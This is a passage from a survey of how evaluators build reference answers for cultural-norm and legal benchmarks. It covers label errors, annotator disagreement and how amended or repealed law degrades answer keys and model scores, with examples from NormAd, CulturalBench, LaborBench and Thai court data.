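*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines a corrected release of NormAd, in which 797 of the 2,615 items are neutral. It points out that a single answer has to cover both whether the norm applies to the story and whether the character follows it. The country shown with a neutral item also isn't the one the story came from. In one item, Maria greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The story came from Austria, but the model is shown "Peru", and the hidden rule is about dressing neatly. Knowledge about Peru would not lead a model to the reference answer, "neither".

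Singh and colleagues then tested the two decisions with separate prompts on seven models. They scored each with Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers:

J = share of positives correctly identified + share of negatives correctly identified − 1

The average J for judging whether the norm applies was 0.63 when the rule was given and 0.05, close to guessing, when only the country was given. J for judging whether the character follows the norm fell much less, from 0.88 to 0.53.

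A clearer prompt does not solve this, because the models are missing the rule and no wording of the options can supply it. Adding a definition of "neither" raised the share of neutral items that models got right by 33 percentage points when they were given the rule, but by only 12 points when they were given only the country. With a four-option version, models given only the country got 69% of neutral items right, but they also called 59% of the "yes" and "no" items irrelevant.

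### Newer scores, and a puzzling one for GPT-5

Neutral items make up 30.5% of the corrected release, so a model that never answers "neither" would score only 69.5% even if it answered every other item correctly. The table compares the original results with those of the two strongest models Singh and colleagues tested. The last row is calculated from their results for each label.

| Context | Best models in the original paper | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | People |
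|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 87.6% | 89.5% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Value and country | 59–63% | 62.6% | 71.5% | 91.6% (36 items) |
| Country alone | 51–56% | 55.9% | 65.3% | Not measured |
| Country alone, without neutral items | Not reported | 80% | 94% | Not measured |

GPT-5.6's overall country score is no better than those of models from 2024, and a small Mistral model scores almost the same (55.7%). The overall score includes the neutral items, of which GPT-5.6 got 1% right and Gemini 0%. Without those items, Gemini agrees with the labels 94% of the time from the country's name alone.

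That result also limits how much we can blame on faulty "yes" and "no" labels, since a model could hardly match so many of them if they were arbitrary. But it doesn't prove that residents would agree with the labels, because the Cultural Atlas and NormAd are both public and Gemini may have learned their contents. GPT-5.6 scored lower mostly because it accepted behaviour that the Atlas treats as rude. When forced to choose between "yes" and "no", it accepted 19 of 22 breaches of Latin American gift etiquette, while Gemini accepted one.

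In an earlier experiment, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, gave models the NormAd stories with and without the country. Surprisingly, including the country lowered GPT-5's score from 59.19% to 53.74%, while it raised the score of Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B from 63.20% to 70.48%. Neutral items cannot explain GPT-5's drop, because the researchers had left them out.

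GPT-5's score fell by 5.5 points when the country was named, so naming it must have turned some right answers into wrong ones. If the researchers used all 1,818 "yes" and "no" items, the net loss was about 99 answers, which is more than chance would easily produce. Borah and colleagues suggest that heavily instruction-tuned models fall back on Western defaults and respond less to a country's name, but a model that ignored the country would score about the same with or without the name.

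Faulty labels could explain a loss of that size. In one British item, Alice confirms a time and arrives ten minutes late, and the label is "no". Someone who knows Britain well might consider ten minutes forgivable, so naming the country could lead a well-informed model away from the label. If 13% of the labels are doubtful, about 240 items are affected, which is more than enough to produce a net loss of 99. But doubtful labels cannot explain why GPT-5 got nearly half the items wrong, or why Llama-3-8B gained seven points on the same labels.

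A problem in the test seems more likely to explain GPT-5's low score. A program that always answered "yes" would score 51.9% on these items, so GPT-5 barely beat it, while the small Mistral model reached 79% in the later study. Borah and colleagues' results on another test also look odd. They report 64.71% for Llama-3-8B on the hard version of CulturalBench, which covers customs in 45 countries and regions. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the test in *CulturalBench* (2024), measured 36.0% for the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B and 61.5% for the best model they tried, OpenAI's o1. The two teams probably scored the answers differently, and the prompts or the way replies were read may have lowered GPT-5's results.

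Singh and colleagues did not test models without naming the country, so their results neither confirm nor refute the drop. Until someone repeats the comparison, the drop is weak evidence that naming a country makes strong models worse.

### Asking several residents

An evaluator can ask people who know the place instead of relying on a guide. The main collections of such answers differ in how they treat disagreement and in what they discard.

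| Collection | Who supplied the answers | Treatment of disagreement | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | An etiquette guide, adapted by GPT-4-turbo | One label per story | 93 stories whose rule or value did not fit |
| BLEnD | Five local people per question | Keeps every valid answer with its number of votes | Invalid answers and "I don't know" |
| CulturalBench | Five local people per question | An answer needs four votes, and several can pass | Questions on which no answer got four votes |

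*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers daily life in 16 countries and regions, with questions such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Nearly all the annotators had spent more than half their lives in the country or region they answered for, and each could give up to three answers per question. Reviewers merged different wordings of the same answer. On average, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of five.

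Most of BLEnD's questions concern habits rather than norms. A family that eats dinner at an unusual hour breaks no rule, so BLEnD can't replace NormAd's judgments of what is acceptable. It does suggest that agreement is low, at 63%, when people describe their own culture.

A panel of five is also small. If 60% of a country gives one answer and 40% gives another, the minority answer will win the panel's vote about 32% of the time. BLEnD's short-answer test reduces this risk by accepting any answer that an annotator gave. That is lenient, because a model's reply counts as correct even if it matches only one person's unusual habit.

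Chiu and colleagues took the opposite approach with CulturalBench. They chose annotators by nationality and by where they had lived before age 18, and kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. This cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696. With the same 60–40 split, and one answer per person, this rule discards the question 58% of the time, keeps the majority answer 34% of the time and keeps the minority answer 9% of the time. When 90% of people agree, the rule keeps the question about 92% of the time. The filter makes the answers more reliable, but the test then mostly covers customs on which people agree, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles a custom that divides a country.

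CulturalBench allows for customs with more than one right answer. Annotators could select several options, and 142 of the questions have at least two correct answers. For example, a panel may accept both chopsticks and spoons as utensils that Chinese people usually use. The models tested in 2024 averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on those with several, while people's scores on the two types differed by only 6.1 points. Allowing only one correct answer per question would have hidden this weakness in the models.

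Not knowing a custom is different from disagreeing about it. When Chiu and colleagues looked again at rejected questions about Britain and the United States, they found that most annotators had answered "I don't know" to some of them. People in England couldn't answer questions about Welsh customs, so the researchers gave those questions to people living in Wales. Myung and colleagues instead replaced each "I don't know" with a reply from someone else, until they had five answers or more than five people had said they didn't know. Questions received about one "I don't know" on average, and nearly two in Northern Nigeria. Replacing these replies gives a fuller answer key, but it can make a little-known custom look like common knowledge. The stored reference should therefore keep the number of "I don't know" replies, as with "don't know" responses in surveys.

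In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs, again with at least five local speakers for each new pair. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the answer with the most votes, and the wrong options come from other countries. Reviewers flagged a question for removal if more than one option was correct. This avoids marking a good answer wrong, but it removes questions about customs that several countries share.

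The short-answer results show that a model can score low even when it has information about the custom. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5% on the new datasets. On the same questions about Morocco, it scored 31.2% in Arabic and 43.4% in English. The scoring requires an exact match after some adjustment for word forms, so part of the gap may come from spelling and dialect.

### Who a norm binds

A label can also be wrong about which people follow a norm. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected norms from researchers in 49 countries and from existing collections, and added universal norms from sources such as human-rights documents. Three annotators checked whether each norm was universal or specific to a culture. The team kept the 3,323 of 4,345 candidates for which at least two annotators confirmed the proposed label.

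All three annotators agreed on at least 98.6% of the culture-specific norms that were kept. When two people labelled 100 norms from scratch, however, kappa was 0.78, equivalent to about 89% agreement on a balanced sample. The first figure is higher partly because it leaves out the rejected norms. People may also approve a label they are shown more readily than they would choose it themselves, which is another reason for caution about NormAd's validation.

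ScopeBench includes a norm against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which Liang and colleagues attribute to Chinese dining etiquette. In one of their tasks, a model judges separately whether a norm is tied to each of four countries, and a "yes" for any country other than the source counts as an error. The same taboo exists in Japan, so if Japan is among the four and the answer key lists only China, a model that knows the taboo exists in both countries will be marked wrong. Liang and colleagues keep every source when they merge duplicate norms, but this helps only if someone submitted the norm for each country that has it. As with NormAd's neutral items, a norm's absence from a country's list is poor evidence that people there don't follow it.

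### Adding legal rules and expert rubrics

SafeWorld, a 2024 collection by Yin and colleagues, covers both cultural norms and legal rules, and is the source of some of ScopeBench's norms. It suits questions like the one about joining a South Korean family's card game, where a good reply may need to address both custom and law, with each checked against its own reference answer.

OpenAI's IndQA, released in 2025, relies on expert judgment instead of votes. Indian specialists in fields such as food, literature and history wrote the questions in Indian languages, each with an ideal answer and a rubric listing the points a good reply should contain. A model then marks replies against the rubric. A rubric allows for more detail than a "yes" or "no", and could, for instance, give credit for explaining that a wedding custom differs between two regions. But it doesn't record how many people follow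 each version, so an evaluator can't tell whether the expert described common practice or an ideal.

OpenAI also kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed. This makes the test harder, so a low score doesn't show how often a model would be wrong about Indian customs in ordinary use. Selecting questions this way can also distort comparisons with other developers' models, because OpenAI didn't choose the questions based on those models' failures.

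## Building reference answers from statutes and court decisions

Evaluators can use residents' votes as a reference answer about custom, but they have to trace a legal answer to a statute, regulation or court ruling. Which of these applies often depends on details that the question leaves out.

### What has to be settled first

Whether a landlord in the United States needs a reason to evict a tenant depends on the state. According to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2021), only four states and Washington, D.C., had "just cause" statutes, which require landlords to disclose a clearly defined reason. United for Impact's *Temple University announces new database of eviction laws* names the states as California, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Oregon. Both the count and the list come from Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Eviction Laws Database* (2021). The answer can also vary within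 a state, because cities and counties may add their own rules. The database has a separate dataset of state, county and local law for 30 sample places.

The evaluator also needs to know which texts count and which one prevails when they conflict. In most countries the constitution ranks highest, followed by statutes passed by the legislature, and then by regulations issued by ministries or agencies under a statute. Official guidance on how an agency applies the rules ranks lower still and often does not bind courts. In a federal country, valid federal law usually overrides conflicting state law.

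The answer to a legal question can be in a text that ranks below a statute. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* that in Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on whether unemployed people may look only for part-time work is in regulations or policy documents. A model that searched only statutes would answer "no" for these states, and an evaluator whose answer key included regulations would mark that answer wrong.

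The date matters because legal codes often keep old rules beside new ones. Section 1423 of Vermont's unemployment law contains two earnings tests for extended benefits. One applies to benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993, and the other to those that began later. A worker who claims today has to meet only the second.

Court rulings can change what a text means. In common-law systems, such as those of the United States, Britain and Australia, earlier decisions are themselves a source of law, and a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it. The civil-law systems of most of Europe, Latin America and parts of Asia rely mainly on codes and statutes (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025, *LEXam*). The difference is smaller in practice. American unemployment insurance, for example, is largely statutory, and in South Korea, a civil-law country, the Supreme Court's full bench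 can set an interpretation that later courts generally follow. An evaluator in either kind of system therefore has to read the statute together with the rulings on it.

### Four ways to obtain a reference answer

The simplest legal reference answer is a yes-or-no answer based on a statute. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, took such answers for Housing Statute QA from the Legal Services Corporation's database, for which legally trained researchers and students had answered questions about eviction law and cited the statutes. When an original question allowed several answers, Zheng and colleagues turned each option into its own yes-or-no question. For example, "What types of landlord does eviction law explicitly regulate?" became five questions, including one about landlords of floating homes.

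This makes scoring easy, but a single misreading by the original researcher can now produce several wrong labels. The statutes cited for the original question may also be irrelevant to some of the new questions. The labels describe the law on 1 January 2021, whereas the statute texts come from a legal website's 2021 editions, or the latest available edition where there was none for 2021. A model may therefore receive a different text from the one the researchers read.

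A decided case supplies an outcome and the court's reasons for it. Collections of decided cases can be very large because courts have already written the answers. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) describes a Chinese dataset, CAIL, with 2.6 million criminal cases under 183 articles of the criminal code, in which a model predicts the judgment from the facts. But a court decides a dispute between particular parties on the evidence they bring, and a good claim can fail because someone filed it late. The outcome alone is therefore weak evidence of the general rule, so the reference should include the ground on which the court decided.

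Law exams come with answers that experts wrote for marking. Fan and colleagues collected 340 exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023 on Swiss, European and international law. Their dataset, LEXam, contains 2,841 open questions with model answers and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. They generated the multiple-choice questions by recombining statements from 761 original ones, so the questions are less varied than 4,696 separately written ones would be. Unlike most real clients, an examiner can supply every relevant fact and choose a problem with a defensible solution. Each model answer reflects the law in the year of its exam, and the dataset records that year.

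In an expert-coded table, lawyers answer the same questions for many jurisdictions. Hariri and Ho built LaborBench, a set of about 3,700 questions, from one such table, the 2023 edition of the US Department of Labor's comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. The comparison takes about half a dozen lawyers roughly six months to compile. The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2026* covers 190 economies and ten topics, such as pay, parenthood and pensions, with data current as of 1 October 2025.

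International tables need standard assumptions to make countries comparable. The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2022* (2022) acknowledged that its index covered only the largest business city in each country, which makes it less representative of federal countries. It used the laws that apply to the most populous group when different groups in a country live under different laws. A reference answer from this index could be wrong for a woman who lives in another state or belongs to a minority religious community with its own marriage law.

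| Method | Example | Who supplies the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading of a statute | Housing Statute QA: 6,853 questions with supporting statutes, 9,297 without | Legally trained researchers and students | Leaves out conditions and exceptions |
| Decided case | CAIL: 2.6 million cases | The court | The outcome may depend on evidence or procedure |
| Examination answer | LEXam: 7,537 questions | Law professors | Tidy facts and one expert's solution |
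| Coded table | LaborBench: about 3,700 questions; the World Bank's index: 190 economies | Government lawyers; the World Bank's project team | Omissions and standard assumptions |

These methods overlap, since Housing Statute QA also began as a coded table. Whichever one an evaluator uses, the record should include the provision and its dates. LawAtlas' *Codebook for Eviction Laws* (2018) requires the legal text, an effective date and a "valid through" date. The "valid through" date is either the day before an amendment took effect or the last day a researcher confirmed that the law was in force. Storing the two kinds of date separately would be better, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a rule has ended or just hasn't been checked since.

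### One question in two states

One LaborBench question is whether a state can recover overpaid food stamps by deducting money from a person's unemployment benefit. The answer is "false" unless a legal provision explicitly authorizes the deduction. STARA, a statute-search system, answered "true" for West Virginia and Michigan, but the benchmark's key was "false" for both. Afane and colleagues, whose research group developed STARA, then checked both states.

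| | West Virginia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | W. Va. Code § 21A-6-17 | Mich. Comp. Laws § 421.11 |
| What it authorises | Deducting overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefit | Sharing information with the federal department responsible for food stamps |
| Does it make the exception? | Yes | No |
| Label in the original key | False | False |
| Correct label | True | False |

A keyword search would find either provision because both connect unemployment insurance with food stamps, but only the first lets the state take the money. The Department of Labor's table omitted the first provision, so the benchmark penalised a correct answer.

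Rules with exceptions can be harder to reduce to a true-or-false label. Colorado lets claimants look only for part-time work if they have medical documentation of an impairment and can work part-time. One LaborBench question is whether a state accepts a part-time search, and Afane and colleagues label Colorado "true" because of this exception. That label fits the Department of Labor's categories, but answering only "yes" would mislead a healthy claimant.

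Afane and colleagues label Utah "no" on whether the state waives repayment of an unemployment overpayment caused by its own mistake, because the provision they quote exempts the recipient only from legal fees and costs. However, that provision is in a chapter on public assistance, and Utah's unemployment insurance law is in the next chapter. An evaluator should check whether the provision governs unemployment benefits before relying on the label.

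### How many labels were wrong

The West Virginia omission was one of many. Afane and colleagues tested STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. In 181 cases it answered "true" where the key had "false", and on review they found that STARA was right in 135 of them. Those 135 errors make up 8.2% of the key's labels, so a model that answered every question correctly would have scored only about 92% on the original key. Correcting the key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

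The audit found nine errors in the answer key for Michigan's 31 questions and none in the keys for Arizona or Kentucky. A model could therefore appear to know Kentucky's law better than Michigan's only because Michigan's answer key had more errors.

All 135 were existing provisions that the key treated as absent. This is the most likely kind of mistake in a coded table, because a single provision proves a "yes", while a "no" requires a search of the whole code. The conversion to yes-or-no questions may have added some errors. One of the original tables lists only states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one, and Hariri and Ho labelled every state missing from it "no", although a missing entry is weaker evidence than a lawyer's explicit "no".

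The audit has limits. Two of its authors created LaborBench, and the same research group developed STARA. The reviewers did not systematically recheck questions where the answer was "no" in both STARA's output and the key, so there may be more omissions. Some corrections were also matters of judgment, such as counting a Minnesota programme as self-employment assistance because it works in much the same way. The paper also illustrates Colorado's part-time rule with a statute that appears to be Connecticut's.

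Another 44 of the 181 disagreements were reasoning errors by STARA, many of them involving expired rules. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, STARA cited a method that applied only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The question did not specify whether an expired provision still in the code should count, and adding "for a claim filed today" would have removed the ambiguity.

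### Whether the rule still governs the case

Most legal benchmarks take the governing rule as given and test whether a model can apply it. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests the steps before applying the rule, using 479 multiple-choice questions on Korean law.

In 100 of the questions, the model is given a summary of a real judgment and a description of a change in the law. It must choose when the act and the trial would have to take place for a court to reach a similar conclusion. Suppose South Korea enacts a harsher penalty in March, and the new law takes effect in September. Someone who acts in June and stands trial in October would generally face the old penalty, because the law in force at the time of the act applies. If the new penalty were lighter, the new law would generally apply. A model that used only the trial date would get the first case wrong.

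Of these 100 questions, 48 concern changes of precedent, 44 concern statutes that the Constitutional Court invalidated, and eight concern amended statutes. The test is therefore mostly about how courts change the law, even though this is a civil-law system.

In another 279 questions, the model receives a request for legal advice and some statutory provisions, and must decide whether the provisions are sufficient and, if not, which one is missing. In the last 100, it must identify what changed to make courts reach a different conclusion than before: society's norms, the legal text, the courts' interpretation, or factual conditions such as technology.

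OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, did much worse on the timing questions when the old rule governed than when the new one did. With minimal reasoning, it got 5% of the old-rule questions and 60% of the new-rule questions right. At its highest reasoning setting, it got 49% and 77% right. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the 5% score at the minimal setting means the model was systematically picking the wrong period.

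A law professor reviewed the tasks and answer options, and the team consulted a legal practitioner. Still, the 279 questions about missing provisions come from only 22 requests for advice, so a few legal problems strongly affect the score. The researchers also used GPT-5 to filter the questions, keeping those where it reached the same conclusion from the correct statute alone as it did when shown the expert's answer. This helped remove outdated advice, but it may also have removed problems that GPT-5 found difficult.

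### When the law has no single answer

Jung and colleagues excluded cases where the interpretation was controversial. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also means that a good score is not evidence that a model can handle contested questions.

When courts disagree, the evaluator can sometimes get a single answer by specifying the court. Two federal appeals courts in the United States may interpret the same statute in opposite ways, and each interpretation binds the federal trial courts in that court's region until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict. If the question doesn't include a region, or if no court with authority in that region has ruled, the reference should contain both interpretations.

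A 5–4 decision binds lower courts just as a unanimous one does, so an evaluator should not treat the vote like a survey result and assign the majority's answer a probability of 56%. The vote is still worth storing because it shows that competent judges found the other answer persuasive. Jung and colleagues cite earlier work that used split votes at the European Court of Human Rights to test whether models recognise difficult cases.

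If a higher court reverses a decision, the lower court's ruling is no longer a sound reference for what the law is, though it remains the correct answer to a question about how that court ruled. Anyone who builds reference answers from cases therefore has to record what happened on appeal.

Other questions stay open because the law uses a flexible standard, such as "reasonable". California can waive repayment of unemployment benefits if the recipient was not at fault and recovery would be "against equity and good conscience". This waiver clearly exists, although the Department of Labor's table omitted it. Whether it covers a person who has already spent the money on rent depends on how officials and judges apply the phrase. For such questions, the reference should list the relevant factors and give clear examples on each side. Several lawyers should also answer independently to show the range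 of defensible conclusions.

A clear rule may also have little effect in practice. California and Washington have statutes that authorise self-employment assistance, which lets people start a business while they receive unemployment benefit, but neither state has an active programme. Afane and colleagues label both states "true" because the question included authorising legislation, but an unemployed Californian who wants to join a programme needs the answer "false".

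The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law* scores law and practice separately. Its 2026 global scores are 67% for women's legal rights compared with men's, 47% for the policies and institutions needed to make the laws effective, and 53% for perceived enforcement. The last figure measures perceptions, so it can't establish whether a particular rule is enforced.

A benchmark can include all these items if it labels them and scores them separately from settled questions.

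| Type of item | What to store | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting courts | Each court's territory and interpretation | The named court's interpretation, or both if the question names none |
| Divided court | The majority's ruling and the vote | The majority's ruling |
| Case under appeal | Later rulings and the date of the last check | The ruling in effect on the stated date |
| Open standard | Relevant factors and clear examples | A defensible conclusion that uses those factors |
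| Unenforced rule | Separate answers about law and practice | The answer to whichever the user asked about |

### Grading the verdict, the provision or the reasoning

Grading only the verdict takes little work, but a model can score well without distinguishing one state from another. Afane and colleagues asked Westlaw AI, a commercial research tool, 24 questions about whether particular states exclude groups such as elected officials from unemployment insurance. It answered "true" every time and was right on 17, or 71%. Adding answer options makes a guess less likely to be right. When Fan and colleagues raised the number of options from four to 32 on the same exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%.

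Checking the cited provision shows whether the model found the right law, but it requires reference answers that include citations. The Department of Labor has not released citations for its tables, so Hariri and Ho had to find the relevant law by hand for a sample of 30 model outputs. The models cited the right provision in 73% of them. When the citation was right, the yes-or-no answer was correct only 79% of the time. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but it shows that a model can find the right provision and still misunderstand it.

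Citation scores also depend on what counts as a match. In one test on Housing Statute QA, a search model's first ten results included at least one of the reference statutes for 51% of questions, but all of them for only 24%. Requiring all of them is too strict, because some may be irrelevant to the yes-or-no version of a question. An evaluator should accept any provision, or combination of provisions, that is enough to support the answer.

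Grading the reasoning can reveal a correct verdict reached for a bad reason, but experts disagree on the scores. Three legally trained experts scored 50 LEXam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, of 0.49. The scores differed by 1.95 points on average, so a one-point difference between two models on a single answer means very little.

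For the full set, Fan and colleagues had three language models compare each answer with the professor's and used the lowest of their scores. To check this method, they left out each of the three experts in turn and compared both that expert's score and the automated score with the average of the other two experts. The automated score was closer to that average in 34 to 37 of the 50 cases, depending on which expert was left out. This is good evidence that the automated grader can replace one of these experts on this kind of exam. However, the grader may still favour answers that follow the professor's structure, and averaging over thousands of questions would not remove that bias.

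For settled questions, an evaluator should grade the verdict and the cited provision separately, so that a correct "yes" supported by an expired rule loses marks. Grading the reasoning too is worth the extra effort mainly for open standards and unresolved conflicts between courts, where two lawyers can reach opposite verdicts and both deserve credit.

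## How often the law changes and what outdated law does to a score

A legal reference answer can be correct when an evaluator stores it and wrong a year later because the legislature has amended or repealed the provision behind it. This is called legal drift. Survey answers also become outdated, but a change to a statute takes effect on a fixed date and can reverse the correct answer at once.

The largest measurement of legal drift, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), covers 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts. It compares the text of each cited provision in force on the date of the decision with the text as of 1 September 2026. At least one cited provision had changed in 79,394 of the decisions (50.7%).

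| Court | Decisions | Earliest year | Cites amended law | Cites repealed law | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 1935 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 1998 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 2001 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 2016 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

The age of the decisions explains part of the difference between courts. Lawmakers have had up to 91 years to change the laws the Supreme Court cited, but at most ten years to change those the specialised appeal court cited. The kind of law also matters. Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and again in 2017, so many Constitutional Court rulings cite a text that is no longer in force.

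Of the 1,031 Acts the Thai parliament has passed since 2002, 55% amend or repeal an earlier one. The share rose from 53% in the 2000s to 65% in the 2020s.

### How quickly a test item goes out of date

*NitiBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark from the same team, gives better evidence of how quickly an answer key goes out of date than the 50.7% figure, which doesn't measure this. It includes 3,729 questions on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, based on the 2024 wording. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in those questions no longer matched the current text. One of them is Section 1435, on the minimum age for marriage, which changed with the marriage equality act in 2025.

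The audit counts a decision as changed if any provision it cites has changed since, which can mean several provisions over several decades. The 2.3% figure covers individual citations in one code over two years.

In NitiBench+, another benchmark, 71% of the 1,670 items rest on law that has changed. The items come from Thai court decisions, but 71% isn't the rate for Thai court decisions in general either. NitiBench+ sampled decisions partly by whether their law had changed, and kept only cases in which the court applied at least three substantive provisions. An item counts toward the 71% if even one of its citations is to law that has changed, and about 65% of the individual citations are still current.

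An evaluator can use the 2.3% to estimate how quickly whole items go out of date. If r is the share of citations that go stale in two years, k is the number of provisions an item cites, and t is the number of years, then

P(item is stale) = 1 − (1 − r)^(k × t / 2)

For an item that cites three provisions, the chance after five years is 1 − 0.977^7.5, or about 16%.

| Provisions cited | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
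|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3% | 5.7% | 11% | 21% |
| Three | 6.7% | 16% | 29% | 50% |

The last column shows that a low rate per citation can produce a figure as high as the audit's, given enough time and citations.

The formula assumes that provisions change independently, but one act often amends several sections, so an item's provisions tend to change together. If all three always changed at once, the chance of a change within five years would be only 5.7%, the same as for one provision.

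The assumption that law changes at a constant rate is less safe. On 1 January 2021, China's new Civil Code replaced the country's separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects, so an answer key that cited them would have gone out of date in a single day. Rates also differ between areas of law. Of the sections cited in NitiBench's civil-code questions, 25% had been amended at least once, compared with 72% for its tax questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that half of the court cases from the 2010s cited a section that was rewritten within five years, compared with the 16% in the table. The 16% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a slow-moving code but probably too low for a benchmark built from court decisions.

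### Evidence from other countries

There seems to be no comparable published rate for the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom or the European Union, or for how often courts overrule precedents. The closest evidence shows that laws change a great deal, but not what share of an answer key would become outdated each year.

The French tax code is an extreme case. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected every available version of its 3,696 articles and found an average of 5.69 versions per article. This average cannot be converted into an annual rate of change without knowing how long each article has existed. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions. The standard rate of corporate income tax was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022, so a reference answer on that rate would have gone out of date every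 year from 2019 to 2022.

British data show that counting versions can exaggerate how much the law changes. *VersionRAG* (2025) uses histories from legislation.gov.uk, the official site for British statutes. In 12 of 259 pairs of successive stored versions, the enacted text was identical and only editorial notes differed. In another pair, two versions of a schedule to the Localism Act 2011, almost ten years apart, differed in only one sub-paragraph, though each file was about 105 kilobytes.

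*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 312 questions about German law whose answers each depend on a particular amendment. It also summarises an American study of overruled precedents, in which models were less accurate the longer the gap between a precedent and the decision that overruled it. These findings show how legal change affects models' performance, but not how often the law changes. An evaluator who needs a local rate of change can measure it by comparing the stored wording of each cited provision with its current wording.

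### What the wrong text costs

One case in NitiBench+ shows how an amendment can reverse an answer. A Thai woman with social insurance died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court refused in 2014 because Section 77 quater of the Social Security Act did not include siblings among the relatives who could inherit the money. A 2015 amendment added them. When the researchers gave a model the text in force in 2014, it answered, as the court had, that the sister had no claim. With the current text, the same model answered that she was first in line.

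That second answer would be right for a woman in the same position today, but it is wrong for this case. Dates are easy to get wrong, even in the researchers' own records. Their illustration of the case labels the older text 1999, while the data file has it in effect from October 2002 to October 2015. The answer for 2014 is the same either way, but the answer for a case from 2000 could differ.

To measure the effect across the whole benchmark, Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each model received the facts, the date of the decision and the provisions the court relied on, once in the wording then in force and once in the current wording. Three language models graded each answer on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use, and the median grade was the score.

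| Law the court relied on | Items | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since the decision | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| of which the rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| of which only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

Scores barely moved in the control group, where the two texts were the same, which makes the result convincing. The split between changed rules and changed wording is just as clear. A 1976 provision divided marital property equally between "the man" and the woman on divorce, and the current version divides it equally between the spouses, so a court deciding whether to halve two plots of land would reach the same answer under both. By contrast, an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with a reference to one section, and buyers in some cases lost their protection.

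The length of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured it by the share of three-character sequences that the two versions did not share. Changes of wording barely lowered the score, even when they were large. Small changes of rule lowered it by 0.21 points and large ones by 0.54. The paper describes the sorting into rule and wording changes as manual in one place and as the work of a judge in another, so it is unclear how much of it people did.

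The 0.79-point loss for repealed law has a different cause. A repealed provision has no current text, so the models were given nothing in its place. Most of the loss comes from this missing text rather than from misleading law, and any relevant legal text helps these models by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

These losses are modest on a ten-point scale, but they vary by model. Muse Glimmer, the strongest of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while OpenThaiGPT, one of the weakest, lost 0.09 and 0.48. Using the current text therefore makes good models look closer to bad ones than they are. Muse Glimmer's lead over OpenThaiGPT on the full benchmark was 3.80 points with the right text and 3.39 with the current text.

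Scoring only verdicts or citations would have missed most of this damage, which was mostly to the reasoning. With the current text, the share of answers that agreed with the court's verdict fell by only 1.6 percentage points on amended law and 4.5 on repealed law. An amended section usually keeps its number, so on items where the rule had changed, the score for citing the right sections fell by just 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

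In this experiment, the Thai answer key was right for its date and the models read newer law. An answer key that has not been updated can cause the opposite problem. If its questions are undated, a model may answer correctly under the newer law and lose marks. The experiment did not test this, but the same rule changes would cause it. In NitiBench+, 56% of the items with amended law involved a changed rule. If that proportion also held for the 16% of three-provision items that go stale in five years, about 9% of a benchmark's items would have a changed rule by then. The audit of LaborBench found a similar share of wrong labels, 8.2%.

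### What existing benchmarks record

Most legal benchmarks do not store enough information to detect outdated law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, including LaborBench, LEXam and Housing Statute QA.

| What the benchmark records | Fully | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes cited in the reference answers | 20 | 24 |
| A date for each item | 10 | 15 |
| The version of the statute | 9 | 1 |
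| The date of the statute text that the benchmark used | 10 | 5 |

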